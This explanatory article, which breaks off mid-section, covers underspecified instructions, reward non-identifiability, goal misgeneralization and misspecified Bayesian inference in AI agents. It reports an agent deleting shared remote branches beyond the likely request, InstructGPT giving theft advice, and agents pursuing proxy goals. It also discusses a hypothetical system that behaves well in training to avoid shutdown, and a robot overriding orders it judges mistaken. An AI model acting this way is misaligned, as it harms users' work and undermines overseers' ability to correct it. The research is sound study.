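# Underspecification and the failure of AI agents to consider alternative interpretations

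## What does it mean for a task to be underspecified?

A task is underspecified when the available information fits several tasks, objectives or models of the world that call for different actions. In artificial intelligence, this happens mainly when a person gives a system an instruction that leaves something open, or when a training process rewards behavior that several goals would produce.

Suppose a software team keeps its code in a repository, which records every version of every file. The repository has branches, which are parallel copies where people can work without disturbing one another. A team member types "delete the old branch" to an AI system, and three branches fit that description. `payments-2023` has gone the longest without a change, and the team merged its contents into the main code long ago. `search-old` has "old" in its name and holds the only copy of a colleague's unfinished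 work. `release-4` holds the version that `release-5` replaced, but some customers still run that version and receive fixes for it.

The instruction goes to an agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by acting on its surroundings. The agent uses a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text, to write commands. Software called the harness supplies the model's context, runs its tools and stores its notes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model proposes a command and the harness runs it and returns the result, repeating until the turn ends.

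Somewhere in that cycle the agent settles on an interpretation, or reading, which is one complete account of what a request asks for or how an environment works. The readings the agent can represent and compare make up its hypothesis space. If it deletes one of the three branches and never mentions the other two, it has made a silent assumption. Asking the user which branch they mean would be a clarification, which is a request to the user for information or permission that the task needs.

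*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together do not fix a single intended sequence of actions. "Delete the old branch" would have been clear enough if the user had complained about `search-old` a minute earlier. An instruction can leave open the action, its object or the environment in which the action takes effect, a division that Ji and colleagues take from a US standard for access control. "Delete the old branch" specifies the action but leaves open which branch to delete and whether it is on the user's own machine or on a server that the whole team shares.

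### Ambiguity, missing information and their neighbors

A task can be underspecified in two ways. It is ambiguous if the user's words have more than one reasonable reading, as "old" does here. It has missing information if nobody has told the agent something it needs to choose the right action. "Delete `release-4`" names its target exactly, but the instruction is incomplete if the team requires a manager's approval for deleting a release and nobody has told the agent. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds both forms from the same tasks. One task is to count the lines in a file. In the ambiguous version, the user requests a suitable summary of the file. In the version with missing information, the user names the file without saying what to produce.

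Researchers don't agree on what "underspecification" covers. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) and *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) both reserve the term for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate matter. A wider sense that includes ambiguity is more convenient for studying agents, because in both cases several actions fit what the agent knows.

Researchers also disagree about whether ambiguity or missing information is harder to notice. According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, missing information is harder because it leaves no trace in the request, while an ambiguous request at least contains the competing readings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Ask*, consider requests with several possible referents the subtler problem. Pu and colleagues partly agree. They found that agents often made a confident wrong guess when a request used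 a vague phrase such as "the file", but sometimes noticed the gap when the detail was deleted entirely. The disagreement probably comes from the tasks. Wang and colleagues studied calls to software tools, where a missing detail can leave a required field empty, such as the time for an alarm, whereas a medical question has no such field for a symptom that nobody mentioned.

A request can omit information and still look complete. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request for all users aged 18 to 34. Without the ages, it becomes a request for all users, which is clear but different. They removed such cases from their test set. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, count a rule violation even when the agent never received the rule. Both choices are defensible, but the first measures whether an agent notices a gap that the request reveals, while the second measures whether it does what the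 user had in mind.

A false instruction differs from an underspecified one. If the user writes "delete `search-old`" after confusing two names, the request has only one reading, which is wrong. Contradictory instructions fall in between. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) counts them as underspecified, since the programmer must choose which requirement gives way. Wang and colleagues estimated how common such defects are by asking ten volunteers to write 1,000 requests for 100 software tools. Among the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked key information, 11.3% had several possible referents, 17.3% contained errors and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. The volunteers wrote these requests for the study, so the proportions are only a rough guide to real requests.

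An agent can also delete the wrong thing because it lacks skill, for instance when it knows the right branch but mistypes the command. Experimenters therefore have to show that the agent can do the job when the instruction is complete. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks on which their reference models had made substantial progress with full instructions, and then removed information. Ji and colleagues instead held the repository, the tools and the correct action fixed while they varied the wording. In their logs, agents used the tools competently on an object they had inferred from nearby clues.

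### Where the gap can lie

Underspecification is most familiar in instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of misbehavior by its agents, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case similar to the branch example. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of their names and issued a command to delete the matching branches. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

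Underspecification can also occur in the training signal, the data or rewards from which a system learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the first broad statement of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Which of these models the procedure returns is in effect arbitrary, but they may behave quite differently on other kinds of data. They found that changing the random seed, the number that determines a procedure's random choices, was enough to produce such differences.

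*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Given a series of sentences about the weather (if it is sunny, go for a walk; if it is raining, stay in and read), the model replied with a computer program. Murray and colleagues attribute this to training examples that demonstrate a behavior, such as writing code, without showing where it should stop. This remains a conjecture for GPT-5.1, because OpenAI's training data are not public. The developers of another model, Tülu 3, did publish their data, and there Murray and colleagues could trace several failures of this kind to particular patterns in the examples.

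Underspecification can be defined formally for goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same ways of acting are optimal for both under every condition that occurs in training. For example, an agent might practice only in repositories where the stalest branch, the one left untouched longest, is also the one already merged. "Delete the stalest branch" and "delete the merged branch" then earn identical rewards, and more practice of the same kind cannot distinguish them, a condition known as non-identifiability. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent learns the first goal when its trainers intended the second, and later pursues it competently in a repository where the stalest branch is not the merged one.

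The agent's observations can also be ambiguous. Anthropic mentions agents that mistook a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch for their own. In the running example, a listing might show that `search-old` last changed eight months ago, which fits equally well whether the colleague working on it gave up or went on parental leave. The user's request may be perfectly worded, but the agent is missing a fact about the world, which it can often check before asking anyone.

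### How the same wrong deletion can come about

Suppose the user meant `payments-2023` and the agent deletes `search-old`. The agent may never have considered `payments-2023`, either because the branch was missing from its hypothesis space, say because its listing command showed only part of the repository, or because nothing in the run prompted it to consider the branch. It may have considered the branch but acted as if it hadn't. Or it may have compared the two branches and chosen badly, for instance by treating eight months of inactivity as proof that nobody needed the work. A better search for interpretations would help with the first failure but do little for the other two. The second calls for changes in what the agent does with a doubt it already has, and the third for changes in how it judges the likelihood of each interpretation and the harm a mistake would do.

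The deletion looks the same in all these cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as whether a reading is available to the model at all. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can supply. For example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model with information about only the 2016 film can supply only the second. The paper tests whether a reading is available by prompting the model for candidate answers, having it rewrite the question so that only one candidate is correct, and then posing the rewritten question several times. The reading counts as available if the model keeps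 giving the same answer.

A model's ability to produce a reading under such prompting does not show that the reading played any part when the model was just doing the task. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked models whether questions were ambiguous and, separately, gave them the same questions to answer. Models often recognized ambiguity in the first setting but almost always answered without comment in the second. This suggests that the models represented the alternative reading but did not use it. However, many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, so a correct "yes" may reflect a general tendency to say yes. Asking about ambiguity may also prompt a model to search for alternatives that it would not otherwise have considered.

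Measurements inside the model avoid that second difficulty. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on three small open models as they processed a question and before they had written anything. The probe separated ambiguous from clear questions with at least 90% accuracy, and altering the activity it relied on made the models more likely to decline or ask instead of answering. *FinInteract* (2026) reports a similar signal in four newer open models working on financial questions, one that also distinguished types of ambiguity. These results are good evidence that the models represent ambiguity internally, but weaker evidence that they represent particular readings, since a model could detect that a question is unclear without having worked out what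 the other answer would be.

Repeated sampling takes less effort, but its results are easier to misread. If an agent interprets a request differently across attempts, it can clearly find more than one reading. If it chooses the same reading every time, we can conclude little, because its answers would look just as consistent whether that reading was right or wrong. Richter and Papadakis call this repeated choice semantic collapse and illustrate it with a request for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number on every trial, but the person who wrote the task wanted the largest whole number.

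If the agent did consider the alternatives but chose badly, its working notes may list the candidates and give a poor reason for the one it took. A more direct test is to tell the agent that three branches fit the request and let it decide again. If it now asks or picks correctly, its ability to choose was probably not at fault. If it still deletes `search-old`, the problem is how it weighs the readings. Anthropic's short account of the branch clean-up is consistent with any of the three failures.

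### When it matters

Every instruction leaves out some details, and most instructions work without them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep et al., 2026) cites Jorge Luis Borges's story of an empire whose mapmakers, in pursuit of accuracy, drew a map as large as the empire. Similarly, a description that specified every detail of a picture would be nearly as large as the picture. People leave out what seems obvious and rely on the listener to fill it in by convention. For example, a new colleague told to delete the old branch would know, or soon learn, that the team deletes branches after merging them, and could follow the instruction.

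Users also leave things out because they do not yet know them. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that writes research reports. In 203 cases a junior researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, and in 176 of these the final wording added information, most often the scope of the question or the correct technical term. In all of these cases the first wording had fallen short, so they provide little evidence of how often a brief question is enough.

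Whether a gap matters depends on whether the readings call for different actions, and on what the wrong action would cost. Had the user written "show me the old branch," the agent could have displayed all three and satisfied every reading. Deletion offers no such way out. The stakes can be written as an expected loss. For each reading, take its probability and multiply it by the difference between the value of the best action under that reading and the value of the action the agent proposes; then add up the results:

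Expected loss of action *a* = Σ p(reading) × [value of the best action under that reading − value of *a* under that reading]

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user means `search-old`, and that the branch holds 100 hours of work. The expected loss from deleting it is about 20 hours. If the agent were instead 80% sure that the user meant `payments-2023`, and restoring that branch took five minutes, the expected loss would be about one minute. The uncertainty is the same in both cases. How to weigh such a loss against interrupting the user is a separate question, but the agent can leave a gap in the request unresolved if some action loses almost nothing under any plausible reading.

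In practice nobody gives the agent these probabilities and values, and researchers often have to find out by trial which gaps matter. Pu and colleagues remove a detail from a task and run agents on it several times. They call the gap benign if every run reaches the intended result, divergent if the runs end differently and some succeed, and outcome-critical if none succeeds. The labels depend on the agents tested, so a gap that is outcome-critical for today's models may be benign for better-informed ones. The labels also reflect how often a guess fails but not how much damage it does, which varies a good deal with what the agent can access. Ji and colleagues found that harm from the same vagueness tended to stay contained when a task involved a single bounded object, and to spread much further when it involved shared controls such as the routing of live traffic.

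## Why does training leave open which objective a system learns?

The expected-loss formula requires a value for every outcome, and most people would struggle to write these values down. One alternative is to infer them by watching someone who already does the task well. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treated this as a mathematical problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and searches for behavior that maximizes the total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from observed behavior.

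Many reward functions make the same behavior optimal. A function that assigns the same reward to everything is always among them, because under it no behavior is better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behavior is better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule settles the choice, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about what the person wanted.

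### Rewards that watching cannot separate

The usual model is a Markov decision process. In state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The agent then receives the reward R(s, a, s′). Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

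Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to change the reward without changing the optimal policy. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions come to

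[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential except the first and last is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so the two cancel. The last term shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). Since the agent doesn't choose where it starts, every policy's total reward shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This change to the reward is called potential shaping.

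Suppose an engineer always merges a branch and then deletes it, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One reward function rewards only the tidy repository at the end. Another also assigns a potential of 5 to the state in which the branch is merged but not yet deleted, and 0 to every other state. This adds a bonus of 4.5 (0.9 × 5) for merging and a penalty of 5 for deleting one step later. Discounted to the time of the merge, the penalty is also 4.5, so the two cancel. Records of the engineer's work, however long, therefore fit someone who cares only about the tidy result and someone who also enjoys merging and dislikes deleting equally well.

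This does no harm as long as every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) formalised this condition in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The evidence is sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), where f(R) is the evidence that a true reward R would generate and g(R) is whatever the designer wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy. An agent that takes over the engineer's job in the same repository meets this condition, because merging and then deleting is optimal under both rewards.

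The condition can fail when the agent moves to a new environment. If merges in the engineer's repository always succeed, the records don't show what a failed merge is worth, and a learner may assign the 4.5 bonus to attempting a merge instead of completing one. In a repository where merges keep failing, an agent with this reward could collect 4.5 on every retry and never finish. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, for many kinds of evidence, the learned reward for an action could have any value wherever the new environment responds to that action differently from the old one. Their proof relies on rewards that depend on both the action and where it leads.

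Developers also learn rewards from comparisons, by showing people two pieces of behavior and asking which is better. If people never make mistakes, their answers show only how they rank the options. An agent that knows someone prefers A to B and B to C still can't tell whether they would take B for certain over a coin toss between A and C, so a ranking may not be enough to plan in an uncertain environment. Mistakes can help if, as Skalse and colleagues assume, people err more often when two options are close in value, because the frequency of each answer then shows the size of the difference. Under this assumption, unlimited comparisons of fragments of behavior of any length determine the reward for everything that can happen. This holds only if the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly, and real mistakes seldom do.

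Most of these results concern environments with finitely many states. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous environments, for a demonstrator who acts with some randomness. In a fixed environment, the demonstrations still determine the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for events with zero probability.

### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

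People also make systematic mistakes, so anyone who infers a person's wishes from their behavior must estimate a second unknown, which is how well the person turns wishes into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent this unknown as a planner, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy π. An observer who knows a person's policy perfectly still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

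Many pairs qualify. Let R pay 1 for whatever action the person in fact takes in each state and 0 for any other action. Three very different people would then behave identically:

| How the person chooses | What the person is after | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | R (observed action 1, others 0) | The observed one |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −R (observed action −1, others 0) | The observed one |
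| Follows a fixed routine and ignores reward | Nothing (every action 0) | The observed one |

The engineer who merges and deletes may want a tidy repository and be good at getting it. They may also want nothing and act from habit, or hate tidy repositories and be perfectly bad at avoiding them. Reversing both the goal and the competence, as in the last case, works for any planner p, however realistic. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative, then −p applied to −R produces exactly the same behavior as p applied to a reward R.

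More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. A cautious policy would not protect an assistant either, because for any policy, some reward that fits the evidence makes the assistant's regret (the value lost by not acting optimally) at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why the simplest account is not the intended one

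When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Any pair that fits the person's behavior yields the policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward, so the policy needs hardly any more code than the simplest such pair. Each pair in the table takes only a few more lines to build from the policy. For the third, the program stores the policy as a fixed routine and adds a reward of zero. All three pairs are therefore about as short as any pair that fits the behavior can be.

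The intended pair probably needs more code, because it must specify which habits are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of behavior includes those prices, but not the judgment that the digits should have had no influence, or an estimate of how far each price was from what the buyer really wanted.

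This part of the argument is weaker, and the paper offers it as a conjecture. If the brain works by combining something like wishes with something like planning, an account in those terms can contain a lot of information and still be the shortest way to generate the behavior. A preference for simplicity would then favor the intended account over an empty routine. But it would not determine whether a person is pursuing R or failing at pursuing −R, because a search for the largest value takes about as much code as a search for the smallest, which makes the two descriptions almost equal in length.

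### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot come from observation alone. In the paper's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confident play, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Most people could tell which she wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume she is competent at getting what she wants.

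The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often, with probabilities that follow a known formula. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how far this assumption narrows down the reward. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The probabilities of the k actions in each state must add up to one, so behavior supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state, which are again the potentials. If the same person also acts in a sufficiently different environment, or with a different discount factor, the extra equations determine the reward up to an added constant. If the two settings are too similar, small errors in measuring behavior produce large errors in the reward.

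The assumption that people are noisily rational is also often false. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the three standard models of human behavior as very simple and wrong in most situations. A mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference, because it doesn't average out over many observations as random mistakes do.

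Another option is to examine how the person or system reaches its decisions. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimated her chances from her cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a short program that could scan an agent's code for a part that scores outcomes and a part that chooses actions by those scores, then report the scoring part as the agent's reward. The scanner can be far simpler than the reward it finds. But it would find nothing in a human brain, and even for software, someone has to decide that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning.

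### Equal scores, different models

A designer can avoid much of this inference by supplying the right answers directly, through labeled examples or a programmed reward. But many models can still score equally well, and D'Amour and colleagues measured how far such models diverge. They first confirmed that retrained copies of a model scored alike on ordinary held-out examples. They then applied stress tests, which use examples that differ from the training data in some specific way.

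D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not usefully predict how well it would do on pixelated ones. A larger classifier, pretrained on another huge image collection, was much more accurate overall, but the standard deviation across 30 copies was still 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 points on ordinary ones.

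The language experiment used BERT, a 340-million-parameter model. D'Amour and colleagues trained it from scratch five times and then adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. In the stress test, the models rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings correlated with the share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. A team that chose a model by its test score would not have known which kind it had.

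When copies with equal scores fail differently under stress, as these did, the more likely explanation is that the training data never determined how to handle the new cases. A conflict between the score and what the designers want should instead lead every copy to the same failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink improved its predictions on the training data, so any copy trained to score as well as possible should learn to use it.

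### Goal misgeneralization

Given unfamiliar data, an image classifier mislabels a picture, but an agent may pursue the wrong goal with great skill. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and earns a reward only by getting past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin at the far right.

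Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The designers had rewarded them for reaching the coin, but they had learned to go right, which had always produced the same behavior in training.

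An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only better skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

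The agents might have learned to head for the wall at the end of the level rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where an agent reached it, the agent walked straight through. But each agent also had a second network, the critic, which learned to estimate how promising a situation was and guided the training of the network that chose the actions. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training had therefore taught one network to go right and the other to value being near the wall, both in place of the coin.

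*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that repeated an error despite receiving evidence of it. The agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from one run to the next. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it too, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far below an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so in principle it could have noticed the penalties and looked for the right order itself.

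The likely reason is that partners had always been right during training. The agent never had to learn that a penalty could be a reason to stop following, and its network was no longer being adjusted when the bad partner appeared. The behavior alone does not show whether the agent represented the possibility of a bad partner and ignored it, or never represented it.

Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent's behavior fits some goal other than the intended one and the agent is still capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They count it as capable if a little further training would be enough. The definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally. It excludes failures in which the agent loses its skills, as when they flipped the same agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. That failure did little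 harm, but an agent that keeps its skills can do more damage.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from exploiting a badly written reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) makes this point with CoinRun, where the reward is correct because the agent earns it if and only if it collects the coin. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly on it, but the agent that runs past the coin scores badly on the reward it was trained with. Researchers have produced most of the known examples on purpose, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often it does. The agent that follows its partner is an exception, because another team had already trained it for a different study.

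### What picks one solution among many

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, although Bengio has argued that a learner should keep several hypotheses instead. Something in the process therefore determines which of the solutions that fit the data the system learns, and sometimes it is the starting point. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and case counts from those weeks show only this rate. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 5 grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.15 and D = 20. But about 6% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 30% at the peak of the second. When a computer fits the model to early data, the pair it returns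 depends on the value of D at which its search began.

In CoinRun the starting point seems to have mattered much less, because agents with different random seeds learned the same wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy, a goal that stands in for the intended one, when it is easier to learn than the intended goal. It may be easier because it depends on simpler features of what the agent sees, or because it gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. Training tends to find simple solutions first, which is known as simplicity bias. Going right is simpler than going to the coin because the agent has to recognize hardly anything, rather than find a small object on the screen.

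Which features count as simple depends on the learner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the 102 trials they counted. Nothing in the training favored color over shape, and a person might well have chosen the line. The two networks inside the CoinRun agent also learned different proxies, even though they were trained on the same games. Simplicity bias makes the outcome less arbitrary, but designers still need to know which features their particular network learns easily, and there is no general reason to expect these to be the features the designers care about.

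The mix of training situations is the easiest influence to control. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behavior. But training can include evidence that distinguishes two goals and the evidence can still have too little effect. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, which it could fend off by picking up shields. Apples earned rewards in training and shields never did, but monsters were almost always around in the short training games. In longer games, the agent usually destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on games four times as long encountered many more moments without monsters and learned to stop collecting shields when it didn't need them.

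Langosco and colleagues found something similar in another maze, where cheese was the reward. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents still relied on location until the region became quite large. Non-identifiability, where the proxy never fails during training, is therefore only the extreme case. An agent can also learn a proxy that does fail during training, if the failures are rare or lose little reward.

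*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimize its largest regret across levels, where regret is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. Standard training instead maximizes expected reward, so each situation counts in proportion to its frequency. Suppose the coin lies somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. Under standard training, an agent that always runs right gives up at most a thousandth of the attainable reward, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may leave this behavior in place. Under the regret objective, the agent is judged by its worst level, which is the unusual one, where running right loses almost all the attainable reward.

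The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes expected reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest regret. In its grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret. Such a method also needs a way to generate levels that reveal which objective an agent has learned. Someone would have to suspect that the coin's position might matter before thinking to vary it, and the agents of most interest work in settings with far more features that never change during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants when the user would now prefer to meet by video.

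### Evidence from language models

Language models can pick up an unintended goal from a few examples in a prompt, without a change to their weights. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any unknown values. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before answering, although the prompt included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known. "Ask for what is missing" and "ask at least one question first" fit all ten examples equally well. The same could happen if a developer uses only unclear requests to teach a model to ask for clarification.

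Failures that arise in the main training are harder to diagnose. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, so "give an informative answer" fit the training data as well as "give an informative answer unless it would do harm". But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. In that case, the model learned what the ratings rewarded. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues do not settle on an explanation.

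In 2026, Murray and colleagues traced failures to Tülu 3's training examples. These failures suggest that the problem persists in recent language models, as many narrow habits rather than one mistaken goal.

Shah and colleagues consider two possible results of training a more capable system. One is a system that does what its designers intended. The other is a system that has a different goal but behaves the same way throughout training because it knows that the designers may shut it down if it misbehaves. Any score computed from behavior in training would be identical for the two. Which one training would produce then depends on the same influences that led the CoinRun agents to go right, and researchers cannot yet predict the effect of those influences.

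## What happens when the right interpretation is not among those an agent considers?

Sometimes the evidence fits several objectives equally well, including the intended one. But an agent's hypothesis space may also leave out the intended objective entirely. More evidence does not solve this problem, and it can make the agent nearly certain of a false interpretation.

The standard account of learning from evidence is Bayesian updating. The agent starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis. After each observation, it multiplies that probability by the likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis made the observation, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

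p(hypothesis | observation) ∝ p(observation | hypothesis) × p(hypothesis)

In simple cases, enough observations will concentrate the agent's probability on the true hypothesis. This requires evidence that can distinguish the true hypothesis from the others, and realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the agent's hypothesis space and has a prior above zero. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by a likelihood gives zero. A hypothesis that the agent cannot represent can't gain probability either.

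### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 50% by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. After 100 tosses with 60 heads and 40 tails, the odds are 0.625⁶⁰ × 2.5⁴⁰, or about 4,700 to one, so the agent is 99.98% sure the coin is fair.

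The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth, as the average amount by which the log probability of an outcome under the truth exceeds its log probability under the hypothesis:

D = Σ p_true(outcome) × ln [p_true(outcome) / p_hypothesis(outcome)]

For the 50% hypothesis this is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020 nats per toss (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). For the 80% hypothesis it is about 0.105. The expected log odds therefore move toward the 50% hypothesis by the difference, about 0.085 per toss, and reach 8.5 after 100 tosses. After 1,000 tosses the odds would be more than 10³⁶ to one.

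The agent ends up certain of whichever wrong hypothesis has the smaller divergence from the truth. If the divergences are equal, as they are for a coin that lands heads about 66% of the time, the log odds move up and down at random. After 1,000 tosses, the agent will usually favor one hypothesis by more than a thousand to one, and chance determines which one.

The hypothesis that predicts better may lead to the worse decision. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone offers the agent $1.10 for every tail if it pays $1 for every head. An agent that is sure the coin is fair expects to gain 5 cents per toss, so it accepts and loses 16 cents per toss on average. An agent that is sure the chance of heads is 80% has a less accurate model of the coin, but it turns the bet down.

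### When the model of the user leaves something out

The same can happen when an agent infers what a person wants. Suppose an agent assumes that a user choosing which branch to delete cares only about how long ago each one last changed, but doesn't know whether the user would rather delete stale branches or fresh ones. The agent can make sense of a request to delete `payments-2023`, the stalest branch, or `release-4`, which still receives fixes. But `search-old` lies between them, so neither preference would make it the user's first choice. If the user asks to delete it because a colleague has abandoned the work, the agent will conclude that the user made a mistake and may delete a different branch.

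*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how such gaps affect obedience. In its model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot may obey or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, but the robot must infer them from past orders. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on its best estimate of the weights does better on average than one that always obeys, because it can disobey bad orders.

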